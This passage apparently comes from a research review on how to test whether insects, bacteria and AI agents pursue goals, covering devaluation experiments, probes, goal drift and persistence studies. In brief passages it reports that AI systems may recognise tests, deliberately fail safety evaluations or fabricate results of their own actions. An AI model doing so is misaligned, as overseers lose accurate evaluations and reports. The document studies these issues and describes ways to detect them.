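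Ordinary contingency degradation has a similar weakness when the subject can learn during the test. In the test that paid people in coins, pressing paid off 60 per cent of the time and waiting 90 per cent. Consider a model-free learner with a learning rate of 0.1 that starts with a value of 0.6 for pressing and 0 for waiting. On average, it would have to wait 11 times before waiting had the higher value. If it waited in only 5 per cent of its choices, that would take about 220 choices. Its pressing would look like a habit at first and then like a goal-directed action.

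A model-based learner would also have to try waiting to find out what it brings. Breaking the link may therefore not distinguish the two learners in a task with only one step. Swapping the foods in the rooms does distinguish them, because both learners experience the swap separately from the initial choice, and only the model-based learner can work out what it means for that choice.

### Systems that would act differently if their actions did

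*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea behind contingency degradation into a formal definition. It defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock of the right size can block a pipe and stop the water, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it is not an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of a man who waters his lawn because water makes the grass green. If somebody replaced the grass with a kind that needed less water, he would water it less.

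Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse on a strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. The advantage of going right is

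(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

Learning researchers use the same kind of measure for the strength of the link between an action and a reward. If the cheese is usually on the left, with *q* = 0.1, the advantage becomes −0.4 and the mouse should go left. It should also go left if the ice usually sends it the wrong way, with *p* = 0.25. If both change, the advantage is 0.4 again and the mouse should go right. This last case is a good check for a system that just does something new whenever it detects a change.

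A further test is to remove the action's effect on the outcome. If *p* is 0.5, the mouse's choice doesn't affect where it ends up, and the advantage is zero wherever the cheese is. An agent that chose right in order to get the cheese then has no reason to keep adjusting its choice to the cheese's position. The pigeon that pecked at a signal for food would fail this test, because its pecking depended on the signal and not on the effects of pecking.

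The same method can separate ends from means. The mouse responds to changes in the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. If the researcher delivers cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse should stop responding to the ice. For an office agent that keeps its files tidy, the researcher could make tidiness irrelevant to finishing the job. If the agent still adapted its methods to keep the files tidy, tidiness would be one of its ends.

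Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if somebody rewired its heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if heaters had worked that way, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Likewise, a reinforcement learner usually stops being an agent when its training ends and its learning is frozen, although the training process as a whole is one. By the same reasoning, a wasp with a completely fixed routine would count as an agent only when taken together with natural selection. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) offers a rival formal account in which the machine's origin is irrelevant.

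A language-model agent complicates the division because its weights, the numbers set by training, usually stay fixed while it works, but it can still change what it does after reading the results of its actions. An office agent that stops using its "save" command after finding that it now deletes files has adapted without further training. It could therefore count as an agent by this definition, while a frozen grid learner would not. MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to how wide a range of changes.

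The method's results depend on what the researcher measures. If the researcher records only the mouse's position and leaves out the cheese, the right-hand square will look like the mouse's goal. Similarly, if a researcher records only whether a coding agent's code passes its tests, passing the tests could look like the goal of an agent whose goal is to satisfy its user. The proof that the method works also assumes that the agent responds perfectly to every change, which a real mouse or program may be unable to do.

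### Problems peculiar to language models

Telling a language model that an outcome is now worthless may test only whether it follows instructions. If the researcher writes that reports for the sales department no longer count, an obedient agent will stop producing them. To do so, it has to connect "sales reports are worthless" with its knowledge of which action produces them, so the test bears on Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion, but it provides little evidence about desire. The researcher can instead let the agent discover the change through results. The agent first learns which outcomes earn reward by trying actions, then encounters one of those outcomes in a different setting, where it earns no reward. Nothing the agent reads mentions value.

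Schulz and Scheuber add a control they call a told copy, which is the same model before training, given the whole training history in words. If the told copy makes the same choices as the trained model, a description alone was enough to produce them. The control works only if the untrained model can use such descriptions, so the researcher first has to check this on a separate task.

A model may also have read about the experiment. Köhler's chimpanzees and their boxes appear in many textbooks, and a model that recommends stacking boxes may only be repeating them. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on adapted versions of experiments that had used pictures or videos. Its prompts describe rooms with chests of money, and then change the money, the doors or the routes. The researchers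 also asked GPT-4 to explain one of the original experiments and draw its map, which it failed to do.

That check is weak evidence, because a model can use something it can't recite, and the prompts have been public since 2023. It is better to generate a new problem for every run, with invented names and a randomly chosen layout. Invented names need not disadvantage a large model. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, report that models with more than about ten billion parameters could work out unstated relationships between things with made-up names. The familiar solution should also fail in some problems, for instance because the boxes are too weak to climb on.

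Schulz and Scheuber suggest measuring how predictable the result is by describing the experiment to at least two models from other developers and asking them to forecast what will happen. If the models predict the result, the experiment can't distinguish a real change in the subject from a continuation of what people have written. This rule is strict, because a system that did pursue a goal would often behave just as the literature predicts, so a correct forecast doesn't show that the goal is absent.

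An AI system may recognise that it is being tested, which is a different problem from remembering the test's answer. Schulz and Scheuber compare this to human experiments, where participants who guess what result the researcher expects can produce it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a more serious possibility, in which a system with the wrong goals behaves well, or deliberately fails a safety test, because this serves those goals. To check whether recognising the test affects behaviour, researchers can hide the experimental change in an ordinary task for one copy of the system and give another copy the same problem with obvious signs that it is a test. If the two copies behave differently, researchers can't accept either result without further evidence.

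Deliberate failure is sometimes detectable. Neuropsychologists use memory tests with two possible answers per question to catch people faking memory loss. Someone who guesses on 20 such questions will get three or fewer right only about once in 800 attempts. An agent that scores this badly probably has the information needed to answer correctly, though a consistent misunderstanding could produce the same score.

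Finally, a goal in the prompt may differ from a goal that training has produced. The office agent uploads sales totals because its instructions tell it to, and would do something else if given other instructions. To separate the two, the researcher can start a new conversation without the instructions or any saved notes and see which behavior remains. To find a trained goal, the researcher can train copies on different rewards and then give them all the same neutral prompt. The researcher can also give a copy a prompt that conflicts with its training and record which one it follows.

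*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a suitable measure for trained preferences. It uses Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their game results, to score how strongly learners prefer objects with particular features. Preferences from one stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different objective, so researchers should know a system's whole training history before they decide what its goal ought to be.

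Asking an agent what its goal is cannot replace testing its behavior. In *Technical Report* (2025), agents managing investments were given one goal in their instructions, but by the end of the task they sometimes named a mixture of that goal and a competing one. Such a statement might reflect a change in what guides the agent's actions, or only the text it had read during the task.

### A devaluation experiment for an AI agent

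Schulz and Scheuber have proposed a version of the rat experiment for an AI agent to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour in people. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep responding for outcomes they know to be worthless more often than other people. This may be because their goal-directed control is weak, or because their habits are strong enough to override it.

In the proposed experiment, an agent learns through rewards which response to make to each cue. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The researcher then devalues an outcome, either by telling the agent that the outcome is worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent. The researcher tests the agent without feedback, asks it which response earns which outcome, and switches off the part of the network that leads directly from cue to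 response. If the agent keeps responding, the two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Effect of training length | Knowledge of which response earns what | After the direct route is switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Persists after brief and long training | Poor | Still persists |
| Strong habit | Persists only after long training | Intact | Responds to devaluation again |

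Other language models might predict the first two results of a strong habit from what psychologists have written about habits. Schulz and Scheuber therefore put most weight on the last column, where the agent reads the same text before and after the researcher alters its network. But this part of the test works only if the agent's habit-like and goal-directed parts are separate enough for the researcher to switch off one without damaging the other.

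Schulz and Scheuber have not tested whether extended training turns an AI agent's goal-directed action into a habit, and nobody else appears to have done so. The LoCA test devalues an outcome for reinforcement learners but doesn't compare brief with long training. Momennejad and colleagues gave language models text problems in which rewards changed, but they stated the new rewards in the prompt.

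One existing AI system has parts that a researcher could separate. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMS, a language-model agent built to imitate people's daily behaviour. One part retrieves habits that suit the situation, and another predicts the results of possible actions and scores them. The agent chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of goal value and habit strength. For example, a habitual action might have a goal value of 0.1 and a habit strength of 0.9, while an alternative has a goal value of 0.9 and a habit strength of 0. If goals get 40 per cent of the weight, the habitual action scores 0.58 and the alternative 0.36, so the agent chooses the habit. If goals get all the weight, the scores are 0.1 and 0.9, and the agent chooses the alternative.

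GEMS would be convenient for practising the method but a poor subject for the full experiment. Its designers compiled its 571 habits from earlier research, and a language model assigns their strengths, so the agent did not form them through practice. Switching off the habit part would only confirm how the designers built it. The full experiment needs an agent that developed the two parts through training, without anyone building them in.

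## What tests of AI systems have found

The devaluation experiment for AI agents is still a proposal, but Schulz and Scheuber also cite a text-based choice task in which GPT-3, an early language model, showed signs of planning. Other researchers have run looser versions of the insect tests on language-model agents, in which they rotated the agent's surroundings, made a tool useless, knocked down finished work and switched the goal partway through a task.

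### Turning the maze round

The most detailed of these studies is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, which Arghal and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They instructed GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025, to reach a goal on a grid in as few steps as possible. Before each move, the model received a text drawing of the whole grid, with symbols for the walls, the goal and its own position. It then chose to go up, down, left or right.

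The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes with only one route between any two points. Every move the agent made on open floors lay on a shortest route, compared with 67 per cent of its moves in the densest mazes.

The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped rows with columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes makes a grid harder. Across 300 pairs of original and altered grids, they found no reliable difference in how often the agent reached the goal or chose the best move.

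Rotating the grid is the nearest match to catching an ant and releasing it somewhere else. It rules out crude biases, such as a preference for moving up or right. But the ants had practised their journey before the researchers moved them, so habit and goal would have sent them in different directions. GPT-OSS-20B had no practised route. To set up the same conflict, a researcher could have the agent solve one grid dozens of times, keep the record of its moves in the prompt, and then rotate the grid.

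The agent could also see the goal throughout, unlike an ant on a salt pan. Arghal and colleagues tried hiding most of the grid behind a fog that cleared within three squares of the agent. GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, revisited areas it had already explored and headed for dead ends it had already seen. More reasoning did not help, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B rarely considered backtracking. GPT-5.1-Thinking, one of the most capable models at the time, avoided the walls but made the other mistakes. The researchers abandoned this version because they could not tell whether the agent lacked the skill to reach the goal or was not pursuing it.

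### A key with nothing to unlock

In another set of grids, the agent had to fetch a key to get through a locked door that blocked its way. The researchers also ran a version with the key but no door.

| | Locked door | No door |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% |
| Moves on a shortest route | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Picked up the key | 100% | 17% |

The version without a door serves the same purpose as the arena without a flower in the bumblebee study. It also resembles contingency degradation, because fetching the key no longer achieves anything. Unlike the bees, which did about as well without a flower, the agent took the key far less often when there was no door. Its key-fetching therefore depended mostly on whether the key was useful.

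Fetching the key is weaker evidence of means-end understanding than the bumblebees' use of the ball. The agent's prompt included an explanation that keys open doors and an instruction to collect the key first if a door blocked its path. Nobody told the bumblebees that a ball could serve as a step. A fairer comparison would leave the agent to find out what the key does.

The 17 per cent also needs explaining. When the agent left the shortest route in the grids without a door, 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Such moves made up roughly one in fifty of all its moves. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. Similarly, a learned association led the pigeon to peck at a signal for food even when pecking cancelled the food.

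The prompt may also have caused the attraction to the key, because it included the rules about keys and doors even when the grid had no door. A researcher could separate the two explanations by first calling the key a "dax" while keeping the rules, then keeping the word "key" while dropping the rules. If the attraction came from the training text, it should disappear in the first case and remain in the second.

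In a third set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs, compared with about half expected if it had no preference between the paths. However, it may have favoured that path even without the key, and the published results do not include how often it took the path when the researchers removed the key. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs with the key and 76 per cent without, a gap that chance could easily produce.

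The agent could have been attracted to keys and still had the goal of reaching the square. But if the researchers had tested only grids with locked doors, they would have concluded that it went to the key every time in order to reach the square.

### Looking for the goal inside the model

Arghal and colleagues also looked for the goal in the model's internal activity, as the fly researchers did in the brain. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activity. They recorded the activity after the model had read the grid but before it began to reason. The probe received this activity and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

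On grids 11 squares wide, the probe classified about 76 per cent of squares correctly. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted signals, managed 39 per cent, so the information was present but not easy to extract. The better probe recognised the goal square 83 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on grid size, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its best single guess was on average less than two squares from the goal, even in the largest grids. It was worse at finding walls.

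An agent that makes a wrong move may lack the goal, or it may be pursuing the goal with a faulty map. To address this capability confound, the researchers worked out the best moves on the blurred map they had decoded from the model. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what a meaningless map would score. When the goal lies diagonally across an open floor, two of the four possible moves are on a shortest route, so many moves will match even a badly wrong map by chance. Shifting the decoded goal by the same distance in a random direction would give an estimate of how many. The real grid also predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded map at every grid size, although the difference almost disappeared in the largest grids, so the probe evidently missed some of the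 information the model was using.

A second kind of probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. The best version got the first move right 42 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. So the model's activity contained some information about the route ahead, though possibly only the goal's general direction. If the goal was far below, predicting "down" five times would sometimes be correct.

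Arghal and colleagues also tried an equivalent of the fly researchers' laser experiment on small grids. They moved the goal or the agent in a grid, recorded the model's activity, and copied that activity into the model while it worked on the original grid. In 456 attempts, copying the activity of any single layer they tested never changed the agent's move. Copying all the layers at once changed it, but only in two places.

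The researchers replaced everything the model had computed at one of two places: the part of the text that described the grid, or the point just before the model produced its answer. The first replacement is close to showing the model a different grid, and the second is close to giving it a different answer. Neither isolates a goal signal between input and action, like the one in the fly's FC2 cells. The goal may be spread over many layers, or the researchers may not have found the right place to intervene.

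### Separating effort from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, dealt with the capability confound without looking inside the model. They first measured what each model could do in small separate tasks, then checked how much of that ability it used in a larger one. Their score is

goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

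where *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the result the model would get if it used its abilities fully. A score of 1 means that the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure each any number of times, though every reading contained a random error. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. The score is the model's actual gain over that average, divided by the gain its measuring ability would allow. A model that could average 17 centimetres but actually averages 16.5 would score 1.5/2, or 0.75. A model that measures less well, and could average only 16.5, would score 1 if it reached that height, because it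 did as well as its ability allowed.

To find *R*\*, the researchers asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by a model that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks it judged tallest. Insect researchers also need to check separately what an animal is able to do, since Smith's mud wasps, for example, could not grip the funnel wall to mend a hole.

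In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once.

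Models that performed well did not always score high. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks when that was all they had to do. When they also had to plan the arrangement, they built no better than the other models, so they scored lower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not as much as its abilities allowed.

The researchers also tested persistence by asking the models to build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed partway through. The models could rebuild it or give up. Models that scored higher on the main tasks generally built higher towers, though the Gemini models were an exception. This is the closest test to Smith's broken funnels, but it shares the weakness of any total restart, because a simple rule to stack any loose blocks would rebuild the tower. Knocking off only the top few blocks, or adding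 some while the model was busy, would show whether it continued from the right place.

Counting attempts has another problem that Fabre would have recognised. Some of the weaker models kept measuring the same block because they were stuck repeating their own previous output. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that counting measurements cannot distinguish this from real diligence.

The researchers' score assumes that a model makes a full effort in the small tasks. If it holds back there too, they will underestimate its ability and give it too high a score. A low score may also reflect a competing goal. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, and a model may stop measuring early to meet that goal, as an animal may give up some food to save energy. The researchers also tried newer reasoning models, but these often made up the results of their own actions, which made systematic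 testing difficult.

### Switching the goal

*Technical Report* (May 2025), by Arike and colleagues, describes an experiment close to an outcome devaluation test for language-model agents. The agents ran an investment fund with the overall goal of reducing the carbon emissions of the companies it held. They were instructed to first maximise profit until the fund reached a certain value, then return to cutting emissions. After that point, profitable but polluting shares were no longer worth buying, and the agents were supposed to sell any they held.

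The researchers varied the length of the profit phase up to 64 rounds of trading, then measured two kinds of drift over the next ten rounds. An agent drifts through action if it invests less of its budget in low-emission shares than an agent that has pursued low emissions from the start. If the comparison agent invests 80 per cent of its budget in these shares and the test agent invests 60 per cent, the drift is 0.2. An agent drifts through inaction if it fails to sell the polluting shares.

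All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs and left only a few polluting shares unsold in the hardest conditions. Claude 3.5 Haiku also bought the right shares, but it kept more of the old ones after a longer profit phase. Because its purchases had changed, failure to detect the switch evidently does not explain why it kept them.

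This resembles the behavior of the crickets, which stopped responding to the value of water after three days of training. But training changed the crickets' brains, while the agents' weights stayed fixed and only their input text grew. To find out which feature of the text caused the drift, the researchers replaced the whole profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token (a word or part of one). Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause.

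Arike and colleagues kept the messages to the agent but replaced all its replies with random strings. The more of these replies there were, the more the agents failed to act on their instructions. The researchers conclude that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, but call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. In another test, GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over after Claude 3.5 Sonnet had carried out a profit phase, and Claude drifted more when it took over from GPT-4o mini, though most of these differences could also have been due to chance.

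If copying is the cause, the agent has something that works like a habit but, unlike a rat's habit, ends with the conversation. It would also be easy to study, because a researcher can write the agent's history instead of waiting for practice to produce it.

The agents learned about the change of goal from their instructions, so the experiment tests whether they can hold on to a plan and return to it, not whether an outcome they had come to want through experience could lose its appeal. *Technical Report* also warns against using these tests to compare later models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet already performed almost perfectly on them.

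### Persisting with the wrong goal

More recent models have shown a different failing: they keep going when they should stop. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, adapted a fishing game that other researchers had used to study people. The player has to fill as many nets as possible, each with one kind of animal. Each turn offers different numbers of crabs, octopuses and fish. The player can switch animals at any time but loses whatever is already in the net. The numbers offered drift and sometimes jump, so starting again is often the better choice.

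The researchers calculated how large the advantage of switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. For a perfect player, that advantage is zero. They ran each model 40 times, including Centaur, which had extra training on data from psychology experiments to make it imitate people.

| Player | Advantage needed before switching | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
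|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.2 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.7 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.7 | 20.1 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost never switched | Fewer than people | Too few switches to calculate |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up its first choice of animal in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each of those. The order of the list changed every turn, so it was not just picking the first option. Claude was the most persistent player in the table, but persistence alone does not show that it was pursuing a goal, because its instructions were to fill as many nets as possible and sticking to one animal got in the way of that.

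People also persisted for too long, so persisting too long can't show that a player has no goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to people on all three measures, but Molinaro and colleagues note that the human data were public and may have been in its training text.

The game partly resembles the heated-feeder experiment, in which bumblebees tolerated more heat as the alternatives got worse. In both, the researchers varied how good the options were and looked for the point at which the subject switched. But the bees had to learn what each feeder offered, while the prompt gave the models the size of every offer. A model that failed to switch already had the relevant numbers, though it still had to work out what they meant for the rest of the game.

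The main experiment in the same study let players choose their own goals. They picked one of six potions and tried to work out its recipe, a fixed sequence of ingredients. People chose the same potion twice in a row 54 per cent of the time and gradually learned several recipes. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, repeated its choice 93 per cent of the time, usually settling on an easy potion it could already make. In a surprise test on all six potions, it got 22 per cent right, compared with 64 per cent for people.

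The researchers also had the newer GPT-5.4 play the original web version of the game by operating the page as a person would. It tended to repeat the same potion and ingredients whether or not they had worked. In at least half of its runs, it almost never made a potion successfully. A recipe that has failed can't succeed later in this game, so repeating it is persistence without any change of means, like that of James's iron filings.

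GPT-5.4 may have been trying to reach the end of the session, rather than acting by reflex like Fabre's wasp. Its instructions were to complete the task on the page, and nobody paid it or gave it credit for learning recipes. An agent that only wanted to finish could do so by clicking the same ingredients every time. Researchers could test this explanation by ending the session early once a player had learned all the recipes, which would give such an agent a reason to vary its choices.

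Claude Sonnet 4.5's results show how much such failures can depend on wording. It chose the right ingredients in only 7 per cent of its attempts at potions. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves and the ingredients with actions such as "tuck", but kept the structure of the game the same, its success rate rose to 45 per cent. The potion score therefore understated its ability. Insect researchers could similarly underestimate an animal if they test it with only one kind of cue.

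### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

These studies use different scores, which makes it hard to compare a mouse, a maze-solving program and a language model. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a general score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. It measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is trying to maximise a certain utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome) than by treating every available action as equally likely.

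Few systems pursue a goal perfectly, so the method allows for different levels of skill. For a single choice, it predicts that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(*βu*), where *u* is the utility that the action can be expected to bring. If *β* is zero, the system chooses at random. The larger *β* is, the more reliably it chooses the best action. The score is

max over *β* of the average of [ln *P*(*a*) − ln(1/*n*)]

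where *P*(*a*) is the predicted probability of the action the system actually took, and *n* is the number of actions available.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. A *β* of 0.69 predicts this best, because it also gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. The average of ln *P*(*a*) is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. For random choice it is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible with two options, and one that ignored the cheese would score zero.

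A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because the method allows *β* to be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since consistent avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. A system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect.

The researchers tried the measure on simple programs in a grid with a cliff along one edge. The score fell as they made a program's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, even though the programs still behaved perfectly. An easy target can be reached in many ways, so reaching it is weaker evidence of aim. When the researchers let the method search for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high because the programs always went to the nearest part of the goal area, as if they had a smaller target.

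The score depends on which outcomes the researcher considers as possible goals. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score if performing those actions can count as its "goal". MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. It makes more sense to measure how goal-directed the model is towards an effect of the text, such as a file ending up in the right folder.

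A high score also does not distinguish a goal from a habit unless the circumstances vary. Suppose the cheese is always on the right and the mouse has learned only to turn right. It always gets the cheese and scores 0.69. If the experimenter then puts the cheese on a random side and the mouse keeps turning right, it will find the cheese half the time and its score will fall to zero. A mouse that was looking for cheese would still score 0.69.

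## Where the views part

Moving the cheese can reveal that a mouse that seemed to be seeking it just always turns right. Bacteria pass the same kind of test, because they find a chemical wherever it is, although each bacterium is a single cell with no nervous system. Researchers disagree about whether such a cell pursues a goal, and so about how much similar behavior proves about an insect or an AI system.

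### Whether a simple mechanism can pass

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards some chemicals, called attractants, and away from others. This is chemotaxis. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* explains that most bacteria are too small to sense a difference in concentration along their bodies, so they compare the current concentration with the recent one. According to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, the cell swims straight for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a new direction. If an attractant is getting stronger, the cell delays its next tumble, so it travels further towards the attractant than away from it.

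The steps inside the cell, most of which *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion* describes, are these:

1. The attractant binds to receptors in the cell's membrane.
2. The receptors make an enzyme attached to them, CheA, less active.
3. CheA passes fewer phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY.
4. CheY with phosphate makes the cell's motors reverse, which causes a tumble. With less of it around, the cell keeps swimming straight.
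5. Other enzymes slowly add methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA active again even though the attractant is still there.

Because the last step is slow, the methyl groups reflect the concentration a few seconds ago, and the cell keeps no other record of its path.

Lee and McShea calculated how well this works from recordings of bacteria in a channel with attractant at one end. On a scale where 0 is random movement and 1 is perfect, the bacteria mostly scored about 0.04 for persistence. About 52 of every 100 half-second moves took them towards the attractant and 48 away. Yet their routes were fairly direct, with each extra unit of starting distance adding only 1.4 to 2 units to the path. A person feeling for a heat source hidden under a metal plate took 5.7 extra steps per unit. Lee and McShea warn against comparing the two species because the tasks were so different. They also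 counted only bacteria that reached the finishing line. But a direct route is clearly possible without much intelligence.

*Principles of Minimal Cognition*, by van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken, attributes an elementary form of cognition to the bacterium because its signalling system links sensing to movement, as a nervous system does. If goal pursuit means only behaviour organised around reaching some state, the bacterium qualifies. But nothing in the cell represents a destination or what it will find there. That makes the bacterium a useful negative control, a subject known to lack the property that a test is meant to detect. Anyone who claims that an ant or an AI agent expects an outcome and wants it needs a test that the bacterium fails.

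The table gives the likely result of each design. Some entries come from experiments and others follow from the mechanism.

| Design | What the bacterium does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start it somewhere new | Swims towards the attractant from there | Passes |
| Push it off course | Swims towards the attractant again | Passes |
| Combine something good with something bad | Both act on CheA, so enough attractant should outweigh a repellent | Should pass |
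| Fill it up on the outcome | Should ignore that chemical but not unrelated ones | Can pass |
| Make the outcome useless | Keeps swimming towards it | Fails |
| Break the link between act and outcome | Keeps following its rule, because it cannot learn a new one | Fails |
| Remove the usual means | Has no other means to try | Fails |
| Change an internal goal signal | Has no signal for a destination | Fails |

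The evidence on useless outcomes goes back to experiments that Julius Adler published in 1969. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* reports that the bacteria swam towards some chemicals that they could not use as food, and ignored some that they could. The attractant in Lee and McShea's recordings was one of the chemicals they could not use. So *E. coli* seems to pursue whatever fits its receptors, and food only because the two usually go together. However, *Bacterial Chemotaxis* reports that the state of a cell's metabolism does affect where some other bacteria swim, and perhaps *E. coli* too. Researchers who want a negative control for devaluation should therefore choose a strain and a chemical for which they have ruled out such an effect.

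Giving a subject its fill of something is a weaker test of goal pursuit than making that thing useless to it. Adler found that chemically similar attractants compete with one another, while unrelated ones do not. A cell soaked in one attractant should therefore stop responding to it and its close relatives but still respond to others, much as an animal does when it has had enough of one food. The crickets that drank their fill avoid this objection because the researchers tested them with an odour rather than water.

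Tests on software need this kind of control too, such as a program that repeats its last move if that move brought it closer to the target and otherwise moves at random. This program would do equally well on original and rotated grids, as the language model did. If it fails a test that an AI agent passes, the agent must be doing more than following that rule.

### How much a pass is worth

A test can be useful even if some subjects that follow a routine pass it. Suppose 100 subjects pursue a goal and 100 follow a routine, and 80 of the first group and 30 of the second pass a test. Of the 110 that pass, 80 pursue a goal, so a pass raises the probability that a subject is pursuing a goal from 50 to 73 per cent.

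Suppose those 110 take a second test, which 80 per cent of goal pursuers and 10 per cent of routines pass. If the tests are independent, meaning that a routine that passed the first is no more likely than other routines to pass the second, 64 goal pursuers and 3 routines will pass both. The probability that one of these 67 is pursuing a goal is then 64 out of 67, or about 96 per cent.

The second test adds much less if a routine can pass both tests through the same loophole. Suppose 10 of the 100 routines still pass the second test, but all 10 are among the 30 that passed the first. Then 64 goal pursuers and 10 routines pass both, and the probability that a system passing both is a goal pursuer is only 86 per cent. A bacterium copes with both a new starting place and a push off course by following one rule, so those two tests share a loophole. Several puzzles from the same psychology textbook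 may share one for a language model. By contrast, changing a food's value and then swapping the foods' locations makes a good pair, because learners with a successor representation pass the first test and fail the second.

The starting odds also matter. Someone who thinks only one subject in ten pursues a goal should be 70 per cent sure that a subject does so after it passes two independent tests, but only 42 per cent sure if the tests share the loophole.

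These pass rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for insects. Researchers could estimate how often routines pass by running each test on many simulated routines, including a simulated bacterium. The estimate would depend on which routines they thought of, so someone who argues that the behavior is a routine should be allowed to write some of them.

### What a failure means

Failing the first of these tests should lower the probability of a goal from 50 to 22 per cent, because 20 goal pursuers and 70 routines fail it. But if half the goal pursuers lack a skill that the test requires, 60 of them fail. A failure is then almost no evidence against a goal, because it lowers the probability only to 46 per cent.

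Young children can pursue a goal and still fail because they misunderstand the task. *Hoods Gravity Rules* (2023) describes a task in which an experimenter drops a ball down an opaque tube and the child has to find it. Four-year-olds generally succeed even with three intertwined tubes, but most two-year-olds look in the wrong place even with a single diagonal tube. The two-year-olds want the ball but don't know that it has to follow the tube.

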